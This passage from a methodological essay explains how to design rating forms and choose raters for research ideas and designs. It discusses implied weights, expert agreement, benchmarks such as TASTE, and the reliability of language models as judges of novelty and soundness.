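If a question combines several of these meanings, readers can't tell which one the mark reflects. In a blind test by Zhao and colleagues, experts gave ideas from the team's own model 6.05 out of 10 for feasibility, against 5.57 for the best rival system. They conclude that looking up papers reduced the model's fabrications and made its ideas more practical. But the ideas may equally have been better reasoned and no easier to carry out, since one question on the form covered both.

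### Four questions in place of one

A better form has separate questions on whether the output can be carried out, whether it will work, whether it is sound, and what happens if it is wrong, because the answers often differ. When Li and colleagues asked about feasibility and effectiveness separately, The AI Scientist ranked first on feasibility but third of six on effectiveness.

Each question needs a condition that keeps the others out of it:

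- **Can it be done?** Name the people, the budget and the deadline, and tell raters to ignore whether the result would be any good.
- **Will it work?** Tell raters to assume that someone has carried it out as described.
- **Is it sound?** Tell raters to judge only the reasoning and method on the page.
- **What happens if it is wrong?** Tell raters to assume that it fails, and to give the worst result they consider realistic.

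The anchors, which are the written descriptions of each mark, could read as follows.

| Mark | Can it be done? | Will it work? | Is it sound? | What happens if it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The team could start today with what it has | More than 90% likely | No errors found | Some wasted time |
| 4 | The team lacks one thing and can get it in time | 60–90% | Small errors that don't affect the main claim | A loss that is cheap to replace |
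| 3 | The team lacks several things and may miss the deadline | 40–60% | A gap that the author could fix without changing the main idea | A costly loss, but nobody is hurt |
| 2 | The team is unlikely to get what it needs | 10–40% | An error that puts the main claim in doubt | Illness or injury from which people recover |
| 1 | Nobody can do it with current technology | Less than 10% | The main claim contradicts itself or well-established facts | Death or permanent injury |

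Percentages make "will it work?" more useful, because someone can later count how many outputs marked 4 worked. Soundness needs a separate question because an output can work for the wrong reasons. In a dry climate, the roof panel could earn a 4 for working but only a 2 for soundness, because its heat calculation is faulty. On the last question, ice packs might get a 3, because a nurse can see they have melted and throw the vaccine away. The roof panel might get a 1, because its failures are invisible. An output that does harm when it works, such as a new poison, needs a further question.

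Some evidence suggests that vague anchors cause disagreement. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), three language models scored 900 research ideas from 1 to 10 for validity, feasibility, significance and clarity. The only anchors were "poor" for 1–3, "average" for 4–6 and "excellent" for 7–10. On a measure where 1 means identical marks, the models' agreement was 0.57 for feasibility, 0.21 for validity and 0.10 for significance. Adjusting for some models marking higher overall raised agreement on significance to 0.48. Much of the disagreement on significance was therefore about what a 7 means, and less was about which ideas mattered more.

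Wang and colleagues rated novelty on a scale with a separate description for every mark from 1 to 5, and agreement was 0.65. The judges were different models and were given the relevant papers, so the comparison isn't clean. But writing five descriptions takes little effort, so I would do it even on weak evidence.

It also helps to give raters the prior work they should judge novelty against. In a study by Wang and colleagues, three PhD students scored 20 ideas. The correlation between any two students' scores averaged 0.42 when they judged novelty against the papers supplied to the model, and 0.14 when they judged it against the wider literature. With only 20 ideas, the size of that difference is uncertain.

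Raters should also practise before they start. Bao and colleagues required scientists to answer three practice questions correctly. In one, they had to say whether the claim that exercise prevents heart disease was more likely to be true than the claim that soda improves memory. That catches people who aren't reading, but it doesn't show whether they can judge two criteria separately. An example like the roof panel, which deserves a high mark on one question and a low mark on another, would be a harder test.

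When raters see one hypothesis at a time, even a careful form misses faults that appear only across a batch. For example, Bao and colleagues found that each of 26 language models proposed "no effect" hypotheses less often than human authors did, and that models without step-by-step reasoning tended to propose similar ideas.

### Implied weights

Raters who give an overall mark must weigh the criteria somehow, and most of them couldn't say exactly how. An implied weight is an estimate of that importance from the marks themselves. The usual method is a regression, which finds the numbers that best fit an equation such as this one:

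overall = a + b₁ × novelty + b₂ × feasibility + b₃ × probability of being true + error

Here b₁ is the average change in the overall mark when novelty rises by one point and the other criteria stay the same. Comparing b₁, b₂ and b₃ shows how raters weighed the criteria against each other.

A simple correlation can't show how much weight reviewers give novelty. Suppose reviewers based the overall mark only on how exciting an idea was, and novel ideas tended to be more exciting. Novelty would correlate with the overall mark even though reviewers gave it no weight. A regression that included both excitement and novelty would give novelty a coefficient near zero.

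Raters who give high marks for everything also make all the criteria look important. Subtracting each rater's own average before estimating the coefficients corrects for this, so an 8 for novelty from someone who averages 6 counts as +2. The coefficients then show what makes the same person prefer one output to another.

Bao and colleagues provide the largest example. They used a language model to extract the research puzzle and background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The 26 models then proposed hypotheses from that material without seeing the authors' own. Each author received five of these hypotheses and scored them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The authors also said how likely they were to study each one for a new paper, which Bao and colleagues call adoption.

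Only 6,749 (6%) of the 112,101 scientists invited took part, but they resembled those who didn't in field, age, publications, citations and previous use of AI, and reweighting the sample to match everyone invited barely changed the results. Of those who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

The table shows how much willingness to adopt rose for each extra point, comparing hypotheses rated by the same scientist. Each value in a field's column is the baseline coefficient plus that field's adjustment.

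| | All fields | Social science | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Novelty | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Points of novelty equal to one point of probability | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Suppose a scientist gives one hypothesis 7 for probability and 4 for novelty, and another 5 for probability and 9 for novelty, with equal feasibility. In biology, the first gains 2 × 0.328 = 0.66 from its higher probability and the second gains 5 × 0.120 = 0.60 from its higher novelty, so the first ranks higher. In social science, the gains are 0.54 and 0.67, so the second ranks higher. The weight on probability was significantly higher in biology and medicine than in social science, but the weight on novelty did not differ significantly. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments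 cost more in the life sciences, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

Several things can distort implied weights:

- **Noise.** It shrinks coefficients as it does correlations, however much raters care about the criterion.
- **Missing criteria.** Everything in the regression, including field and seniority, accounted for about 40% of the variation in adoption. Scientists had other reasons for their choices, and the form had no questions about them.
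- **Minimum standards.** The equation gives every point the same value. A scientist who rejects anything below 3 for probability and ignores probability above that doesn't fit it.
- **Wording.** Bao and colleagues told raters that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive, which discourages high marks for surprising ones. Their top anchor for novelty also mentions important implications, so novelty's coefficient may include some credit for importance.

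Implied weights also don't show whether raters weighed the criteria well. A funder who wants more risky projects might decide to change a ratio of 2.6.

### Ideas like one's own, seniority and field

Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even when the hypotheses had equal marks for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts and equals 1 when they match completely. The coefficient for resemblance was 1.28, and they call it the strongest driver of adoption.

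That claim depends on the units. The coefficient of 1.28 is the effect of a full point of similarity, roughly the difference between an unrelated text and an identical one. A more realistic increase of 0.1 raises adoption by 0.13, about as much as one point of novelty. Anyone comparing implied weights should first put the criteria on the same scale or use changes of a realistic size.

Scientists' preference for hypotheses like their own may not be a bias, because a scientist who already has the equipment and data for one kind of hypothesis has good reason to study a similar one next. But it is an unfair basis for judging someone else's idea. In the separate marks, scientists also scored hypotheses closer to their own higher for feasibility and probability and lower for novelty.

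Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the hypotheses, although seniority had no significant effect on their marks for the three criteria. Willingness to adopt was 0.16 lower at the top of a field's citation ranking than at the bottom. Most of that gap came from social science, where the drop was 0.51, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 in the other fields. Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt, about 8% above social scientists, but fields did not differ significantly among the least-cited researchers.

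Bao and colleagues think the social scientists' scepticism is partly deserved, because AI hypotheses in their field also got the lowest marks on all three criteria. But the scientists knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and they didn't rate any from other people. Senior researchers may have their own plans and turn down everybody's suggestions. In either case, an overall question picks up attitudes that the separate questions mostly don't, so a team that relies on the overall question should record who its raters are.

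### Giving the same form to language models

Bao and colleagues gave the scientists' rating questions to three language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's marks correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The models mostly gave marks slightly above the middle of the scale. Telling them to use 1 and 9 where appropriate increased the standard deviation of their marks by only 0.33. All three models are now old, so current ones may do better.

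The format of the question made a large difference. Bao and colleagues tested whether a model preferred the same hypothesis as a scientist in pairs the scientist had marked differently. Deep Research agreed with the scientist on novelty for 43% of pairs when it scored each hypothesis separately, and for 61% when it had to say which was better. The first figure is below chance probably because the model often gave both hypotheses the same score, which could never match the scientist's preference. But answers to the direct comparison changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or asked which was worse.

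The team also trained a reward model, which is a model that learns to predict people's preferences, from the scientists' ratings. It gives each hypothesis a score r for each criterion, and the training method treats the chance that a scientist prefers hypothesis A to B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training raises the score of the hypothesis the scientist preferred, and widens the gap between the two scores when the scientist's marks were further apart. On new pairs of hypotheses, the biology version agreed with scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. For social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. The best ready-made reward models agreed with scientists between 47% and 55% of the time.

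Separate questions mattered here too. A model the team trained only on novelty marks picked the hypothesis that biologists found more feasible just 45% of the time. Anyone using it as a general measure of quality would have done worse than chance on feasibility.

Bao and colleagues say their reward model closes the gap to human peer reviewers, who agreed on which of two conference papers was better 61% of the time. I don't think the comparison supports that. The reviewers judged full papers without seeing another reviewer's own ideas, whereas the reward model was given the scientist's own hypotheses as well as the one it had to judge. Deep Research also reached 59–61% by direct comparison, without training on these ratings. The trained model is better, but its lead over a well-chosen question is much smaller than its lead over the other reward models.

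### "How good is it?" and "Would you adopt it?"

The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues favoured hypotheses that were likely to be true. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' overall scores correlated with excitement and novelty but hardly at all with feasibility. One explanation is that the two groups answered different questions. Si and colleagues asked for an overall score on a scale tied to the acceptance standard at major AI conferences, while Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would study themselves. A scientist who pursues a bold idea may lose a year on it, a risk that reviewers don't take when they score one.

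The contrast isn't as clean as it looks, because the adoption question also told scientists that their answer could reflect the hypothesis's overall quality. There are at least five other possible explanations:

- **Field.** Testing a new prompt may take an afternoon, while testing a biological hypothesis can take years. The differences between fields in the survey fit this explanation.
- **Relationship to the idea.** The scientists judged extensions of their own papers, and the NLP reviewers judged strangers' proposals.
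- **Criteria on the form.** Si and colleagues had a question about excitement, which may have absorbed weight that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. "Feasible" also meant something different on each form.
- **Statistics.** The figures from Si and colleagues are correlations, and those from Bao and colleagues are regression coefficients. Expected effectiveness, the closest thing to probability on the NLP form, also correlated with the overall score, so those reviewers may have cared about success more than the contrast suggests.
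- **Length.** A proposal of a thousand words gives a reviewer much more to get excited about, or to find fault with, than a hypothesis of one to three sentences.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the wording. Researchers would give one pool of raters the same outputs and the same questions on the separate criteria, but ask a random half "how good is this?" and the other half "would you adopt this?". If the implied weights matched across the two halves, the wording would not be the cause.

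### Lessons from grant review

Funding agencies had to weigh novelty against reliability long before language models existed. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers. Each of the 142 reviewers scored 15 of the 150 proposals. The team measured novelty independently of the reviewers, by checking how many pairs of a proposal's medical subject terms had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores.

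The experiment can't show whether those scores were too harsh, because nobody carried out all 150 proposals. A form with separate marks for novelty, soundness and chance of success would at least have shown where the novel proposals lost points.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, whereas the scientists preferred hypotheses like their own. These findings may be compatible, because knowing a field well makes its weak points easier to see and its projects easier to take on. Closeness to a reviewer's expertise could therefore lower the answer to "how good is it?" and raise the answer to "would you adopt it?".

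Sharing marks among reviewers can make the results more cautious. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) ran two field experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 projects. After reviewers had scored a project, the team showed them other scores that had been varied at random. Reviewers lowered their marks more after seeing harsher scores than they raised them after seeing kinder ones, and the harsher scores also led them to look for more weaknesses. This could hurt novel outputs in particular if they have more visible weaknesses, although the experiment randomised the scores, not the projects' novelty. A simple precaution is to save each rater's first marks before anyone sees another rater's, and to keep them after the discussion.

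The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) changed its rating form in January 2025. Reviewers of most research grants used to score significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment separately. They now score two factors from 1 to 9. "Importance of the Research" covers significance and innovation, and "Rigor and Feasibility" covers the approach. They don't give a number to the third factor, which covers expertise and resources. Reviewers still give a separate score for overall impact, with no formula for weighing the factors.

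This grouping keeps innovation separate from feasibility, so a reviewer can record that a project is both new and hard to do. But it combines soundness with feasibility, so a careful plan that needs an unavailable instrument can get the same mark as a flawed plan that anyone could carry out. It also combines novelty with importance, so an original project on a minor question can get the same mark as a routine project on a major one.

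*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 123,000 NIH applications scored on the old form. Approach was the main predictor of the overall score, followed by significance. Reviewers were judging a project's likely influence on its field, not whether they would do the work themselves, yet the quality of the plan counted for more than its innovation. So "would you adopt it?" can't be the only wording that makes reviewers cautious, and the serious consequences of failure in biomedical research look like a better explanation for at least part of the difference.

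## Choosing raters: experts, panels and language models

The clinic's engineer now has a rating form and could ask a refrigeration specialist, a panel of nurses or a language model to fill it in. It may take months to learn whether their marks were right, but she can find out in a day whether they agree with each other. Most studies therefore report agreement, which readers can easily take as stronger evidence of accuracy than it is.

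### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of cases in which two raters reach the same verdict. If two raters chose the better of two outputs at random, they would agree half the time. Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues agreed 56.1% of the time.

When raters attach labels instead, chance agreement depends on how often they use each label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

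κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each pick out 7 of 100 phrases as novel, and 3 phrases are on both lists. They agree on those 3 and on the 89 that neither picked, so observed agreement is 92%. But two raters who each picked 7 at random would agree on about 87%, since 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. Kappa is therefore only about 0.39.

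In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions in short passages of fiction. The writers called only 7% of expressions novel and 8% out of place in their context. Ordinary kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is this rare, so the researchers measured agreement with a version that fixes chance agreement at 50%. The scores were 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit with the context. But this version can be misleadingly high for rare labels. Writers who labelled expressions at random, at the same overall rates, would have scored about 0.74 and 0.71. The writers may therefore have agreed on little except that most expressions were ordinary and fit their context.

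Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who are right 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time. Agreement of 56.1% would mean that each rater was right about two-thirds of the time.

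Real raters often make the same mistakes. Five nurses who have never heard of a cooling roof panel may all call it impossible, and a sixth would probably agree. A physicist would be more useful to an engineer than another nurse, even though adding one would lower agreement among the raters.

### Which criteria divide experts most

Experts seem to agree least on practical questions. Averaged marks were less reliable for feasibility or usefulness than for novelty in both the 2024 reviews and the study by Hu and colleagues, although the feasibility estimate is very uncertain.

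Averaging over more raters raises reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates that going from reliability r to R requires multiplying the number of raters by R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)). The 2024 ideas that Yu and colleagues reanalysed had about 2.3 reviewers each, which gave a reliability of 0.415 for novelty and 0.219 for feasibility. Reaching 0.8 would take about 13 reviewers per idea for novelty and 33 for feasibility. Hu and colleagues came close to 0.8 or exceeded it with only five trained raters, though their ideas were much shorter, which probably helped. Still, training a small panel looks like a better use of money than recruiting a large one.

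### TASTE: discussing, revising and filtering

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a benchmark that tests whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals. The work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and its fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then judged them in four steps:

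1. Four researchers worked alone on each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair talked through its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores. Partners did not have to agree.
4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

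A researcher could not raise the measured agreement just by persuading a partner, because the other pair had not heard the discussion. The table shows how often preferences between proposals for the same question matched.

| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | Any confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Reported agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and the confidence filter. Discussion alone lowered it to 49%, and the filter alone raised it to 59%. Discussion may show researchers what they don't know, so those who still claim strong confidence have better grounds for it. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, and its nine-point lead over the filter alone could be chance. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first score with the partner's, agreement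 was 57%, so discussion may have added something that averaging did not.

Baig and colleagues applied two more filters to produce the final benchmark. The first kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and pairs could now come from different questions. This raised agreement from 68% to 83% within questions and from 64% to 79% across them. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so the second filter limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

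Often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals, so to estimate human agreement, the researchers drew one score for each proposal from people who had not discussed it with the original rater and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the benchmark's label 77% of the time. In a blog post about the work, Baig and colleagues also report 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% estimate also depends on the cap, since removing surplus pairs at random gave results from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could do well partly by matching that person's preferences.

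Nineteen models took the test. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the best of nineteen random guessers would typically also score about 60% on 92 pairs. The models averaged 52%, and their scores were about as spread out as random guessing would produce.

Fable 5 may still have some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent longer reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different research questions. On the 18 pairs from the same question, it scored only 31% when it could see the question. The models' explanations may show the reason, since they often favoured the proposal that answered the question better, despite being instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 points.

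The headline figures may also overstate human raters' lead. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

Baig and colleagues had earlier compared human-written proposals with model-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each set won about half the time, but raters agreed only about half the time. This result can't show that the two sets were equally good, because raters who agree no more than chance would produce a tie between almost any two sets.

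### What happens to the contested outputs

The filters kept 135 of roughly 8,500 comparisons between proposals for different questions, those in which a confident researcher saw a gap of two points or more. Many of the others were close calls, but some were serious disagreements. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share | What the engineer could do |
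|---|---|---|
| Different predictions, such as whether a technique will work elsewhere | 23% | Run a small test |
| Different weights on importance, ease and novelty | 21% | Decide the weights herself |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Let raters discuss and revise |
| One rater didn't know the earlier work | 9% | Give everyone the relevant papers |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Have someone rewrite it |
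| Raters differed on how well it answered the question | 5% | Clarify the instructions |
| Other reasons | 19% | Keep both marks and the raters' comments |

When raters disagree because one of them misread a proposal, dropping the mistaken judgment improves the data. But raters can also understand the proposals and still disagree because they weigh novelty differently. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They heard each other out and kept their preferences. A benchmark that drops such pairs of proposals leaves out the conflict that a scoring scheme has to settle.

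The most novel proposals may be the most likely to be filtered out. Experts have good reason to report low confidence when a method is unfamiliar, and two experts are more likely to make different predictions about a method that neither has seen tried. Baig and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but they do report that the final labels tended to favour proposals that models rated as more novel and harder to complete, so the filters did not leave only safe choices. Researchers could check what the filters removed by having outside raters score the novelty of the kept and dropped proposals and comparing the averages.

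Contested pairs are still useful for testing a judge if it gives probabilities. When four experts split two against two, a good forecast of the next expert's preference is about 0.5. A judge that gives 0.9 is off by 0.4, and one that gives 0.55 is off by 0.05. Squaring and averaging those errors gives a score that penalises false certainty. A test of only clear cases can't detect false certainty about contested pairs, because a judge that is certain and right on every clear case gets no penalty.

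### Would the same experts give the same marks again?

Even a panel that agrees today may score the same idea differently next month. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, every researcher scored six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper close to their field. The human-written idea was the same both times, and nobody told the researchers it would return.

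Overall marks for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study doesn't establish that standards drifted in one direction, despite its title. It does show that individuals were inconsistent. The intraclass correlation was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first mark exactly. Zhang and colleagues report that one person's mark had to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently called a change of opinion.

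Researchers' agreement with their own earlier scores varied by criterion. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.60 for originality, 0.52 for ease of implementation and 0.28 for clarity. These figures don't measure agreement between experts, but a researcher who can't reproduce their own mark for clarity is unlikely to match a colleague's.

The weights that researchers implicitly gave the criteria did not change significantly between rounds. An estimate of what experts value may therefore remain valid for longer than the scores used to derive it.

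Zhang and colleagues also tuned a language-model judge to the first-round marks and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but after the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 (interval −0.77 to 0.45). They conclude that tuning to one round gave only a temporary improvement. However, subtracting one noisy mark per person made the comparison noisy, and the data are also compatible with a lasting gain of 0.29.

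Noise is enough reason not to treat one round of marks as fixed truth, even without a steady drift. With a reliability of 0.586, even a judge that perfectly predicted every researcher's settled opinion would produce scores with a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with a single round of marks. A judge that fits its training marks more closely than that has probably learned some of the noise.

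The engineer can guard against both problems by including a few of the same designs in every batch. If the marks for those designs rise along with the rest, the raters have become more generous and the new designs may be no better. Several repeats per rater would work better than the single one at Duke.

### New wording and new ideas

Unlike a human rater, a formula gives the same text the same score every time. The simplest formulas for novelty use n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) to measure how unusual the wording is.

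Saakyan and colleagues estimated each word's probability from a language model's training text. Their program found the longest run of words just before the word that also appears in that text, then counted how often the word followed that run. If a run appears 200 times and "melt" follows it 10 times, "melt" gets a probability of 0.05. An expression's perplexity combines these probabilities and is higher when the wording is less predictable. For three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, it is (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02)^(−1/3) = 10.

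Writers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was unusual. The researchers defined creative expressions as novel, sensible on their own and suited to the context. Each standard deviation increase in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But even in the most unusual quarter of expressions, about 91% of judgments were "not creative", so a scheme that rewarded unusual wording would mostly reward uncreative expressions. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, so the scheme would also miss plain but effective lines such as "Even when you're here, you're not here".

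In text from the two open models in the main study, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context, a pattern not found in human writing. Pushing a model towards rare word combinations could therefore make its prose worse.

The problem is probably greater for research ideas, because anyone can give an old method a new name. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, point out that measures of shared words miss paraphrases. Embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, catch more paraphrases but still compare texts fairly superficially. Many such measures also rate opposite instructions as very similar, such as "Put frozen ice packs against the vaccine" and "never put frozen ice packs against the vaccine", though following the first could ruin the vaccine.

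Similarity scores are still useful for removing near-duplicates from a batch and for finding papers that someone should read, but deciding whether an idea is new requires a judge who can tell which differences matter.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Schopf and Färber tested language models in that role with RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They combined the reviewers' novelty scores into a rating from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative), and dropped papers whose reviewers differed by more than a point. Seven models then rated 277 of the ideas. With each idea, the models received the titles and abstracts of about 25 earlier papers.

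The models mostly gave 3s and 4s. None of the seven correctly gave any idea a 1, and five never correctly gave a 5. Their marks were off by an average of 0.93 to 1.04 points, which is worse than the 0.86 points that would have resulted from giving every idea a 3.

The models' written reasons were much better than their marks. Another model judged that GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. Very few of GPT-5's claims lacked support. A team that checked only whether the explanations sounded right would have trusted the marks. All seven models are now at least a year old, so newer ones may more readily label an idea as old.

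Newer judges can also reverse their verdicts after small changes to the instructions. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six of them on papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They chose the clearest cases, contrasting highly rated papers that reviewers had praised for originality with poorly rated ones whose originality reviewers had disputed.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed these were less novel than the praised papers. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from the model, and picked the human idea every time. The researchers had made the check hard by including 25 pairs that their strongest judge had got wrong.

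In one experiment, each judge decided whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference. The original instructions warned against giving credit for trivial or incremental contributions. The table shows each judge's macro-F1 score with and without that warning, on a mixture of praised papers and generated ideas. Macro-F1 penalises both missed and wrongly awarded labels and counts novel and non-novel ideas equally, and a perfect score is 100.

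| Judge | With the warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 |

Removing the warning moved Opus 4.5 from second place to fifth and Sonnet 4.5 from fifth to second. Opus 4.6 did well with or without the warning, but it may have had an advantage because it was judging text it had edited to remove the results from the human abstracts.

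Changing the prompt had the largest effect when judges had to choose between two ideas. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another only asked which idea was novel. Switching between these prompts changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included a generated idea, and its accuracy by 52.6 points. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this instability would be a problem even if some of the generated ideas were better than Sternlicht and colleagues assumed.

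On pairs of human papers, the same switch changed accuracy by about 7 points for GPT-5.4 and 21 for Opus 4.6. A team that tested its judge on published papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier of the two, even though it was less steady on the generated ideas the team wanted to score. The extra instability on generated ideas appeared only in these paired comparisons. When judges scored one idea at a time, they were about equally unstable on generated ideas and human papers.

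The order of the two ideas can also affect a model's judgment. In TASTE, swapping the proposals changed Fable 5's stated probability by 4 points on average and other models' by up to 25.

The obvious remedies did little to help. Giving judges five relevant abstracts helped some and made no difference to others. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then changed its verdict after seeing separate papers on each concept. More reasoning helped only slightly, and sometimes made the judgments worse. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

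This matters most when researchers use a judge to claim that one idea generator beats another. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family, and found that changing only the judge's prompt moved the stronger model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points. A 60% win rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that the winner's ideas are more novel.

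### Language models as judges of soundness

Models also overrate soundness. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned ICLR papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 into 1,099 research proposals by removing the results and keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments. They labelled each proposal using the soundness scores that reviewers had given the full paper, and left out middling and disputed cases. Twelve models then judged each proposal under a standard prompt and a strict one that told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong.

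| | Unsound approved, standard | Sound approved, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |

On average, the strict prompt made models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, without making them better at telling the two apart. If half the proposals were sound, the models would be right 58.9% of the time with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. The effect varied widely between models. The strict prompt made Opus 4.6 more accurate, while GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one.

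A language model with these error rates is a poor first filter when good ideas are scarce. Suppose 10 of the engineer's 100 designs are sound. At the average rates, a model given the standard prompt would approve about 9 of the sound designs and 67 of the unsound ones, so only 12% of the approved designs would be sound. The strict prompt would raise that share to 17%, but the model would then approve only about 4 of the 10 sound designs.

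The labels could be partly to blame, since the original reviewers had seen results that the models hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers called unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of those labels will be wrong too, but random mistakes by the researchers seem unlikely to account for so many approvals.

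The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The engineer could reasonably use such a model to catch a design that measures the wrong temperature, but she shouldn't rely on it to detect that the heat calculation leaves out humidity.

There is less evidence about feasibility. The general-purpose models that Bao and colleagues tested matched scientists' feasibility scores poorly, but those models are now old.

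### Testing a judge before using it

These results don't rule out automated judges, but they do mean that a judge's record on one kind of output says little about how it will do on another. The engineer can test a judge on her own designs first:

1. **Sample the real outputs.** Draw designs at random from the system she plans to score, before any filter. Published papers are a poor substitute. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on accuracy is about ±10 points, which is enough to reject a bad judge but not to choose between two similar ones. A margin of ±5 takes about 400.
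2. **Collect expert marks separately for each criterion.** At least three people who know the particular area should mark alone, state their confidence, discuss and revise. Keep both sets of marks, and put contested designs in a separate group instead of throwing them away.
3. **Repeat some designs a few weeks later.** The experts' consistency with themselves, together with their agreement with each other, gives a realistic target for the judge.
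4. **Set aside a test group.** Use one part of the sample to choose the judge and its prompt, and don't look at the rest until that choice is final. Variants of the same design must stay in the same part.
5. **Try to change the verdict.** Run at least three reasonable wordings of the prompt, show pairs in both orders, and repeat each run. Count how many verdicts change. Report ties too, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that even a strong judge could tie on 35% of pairs.
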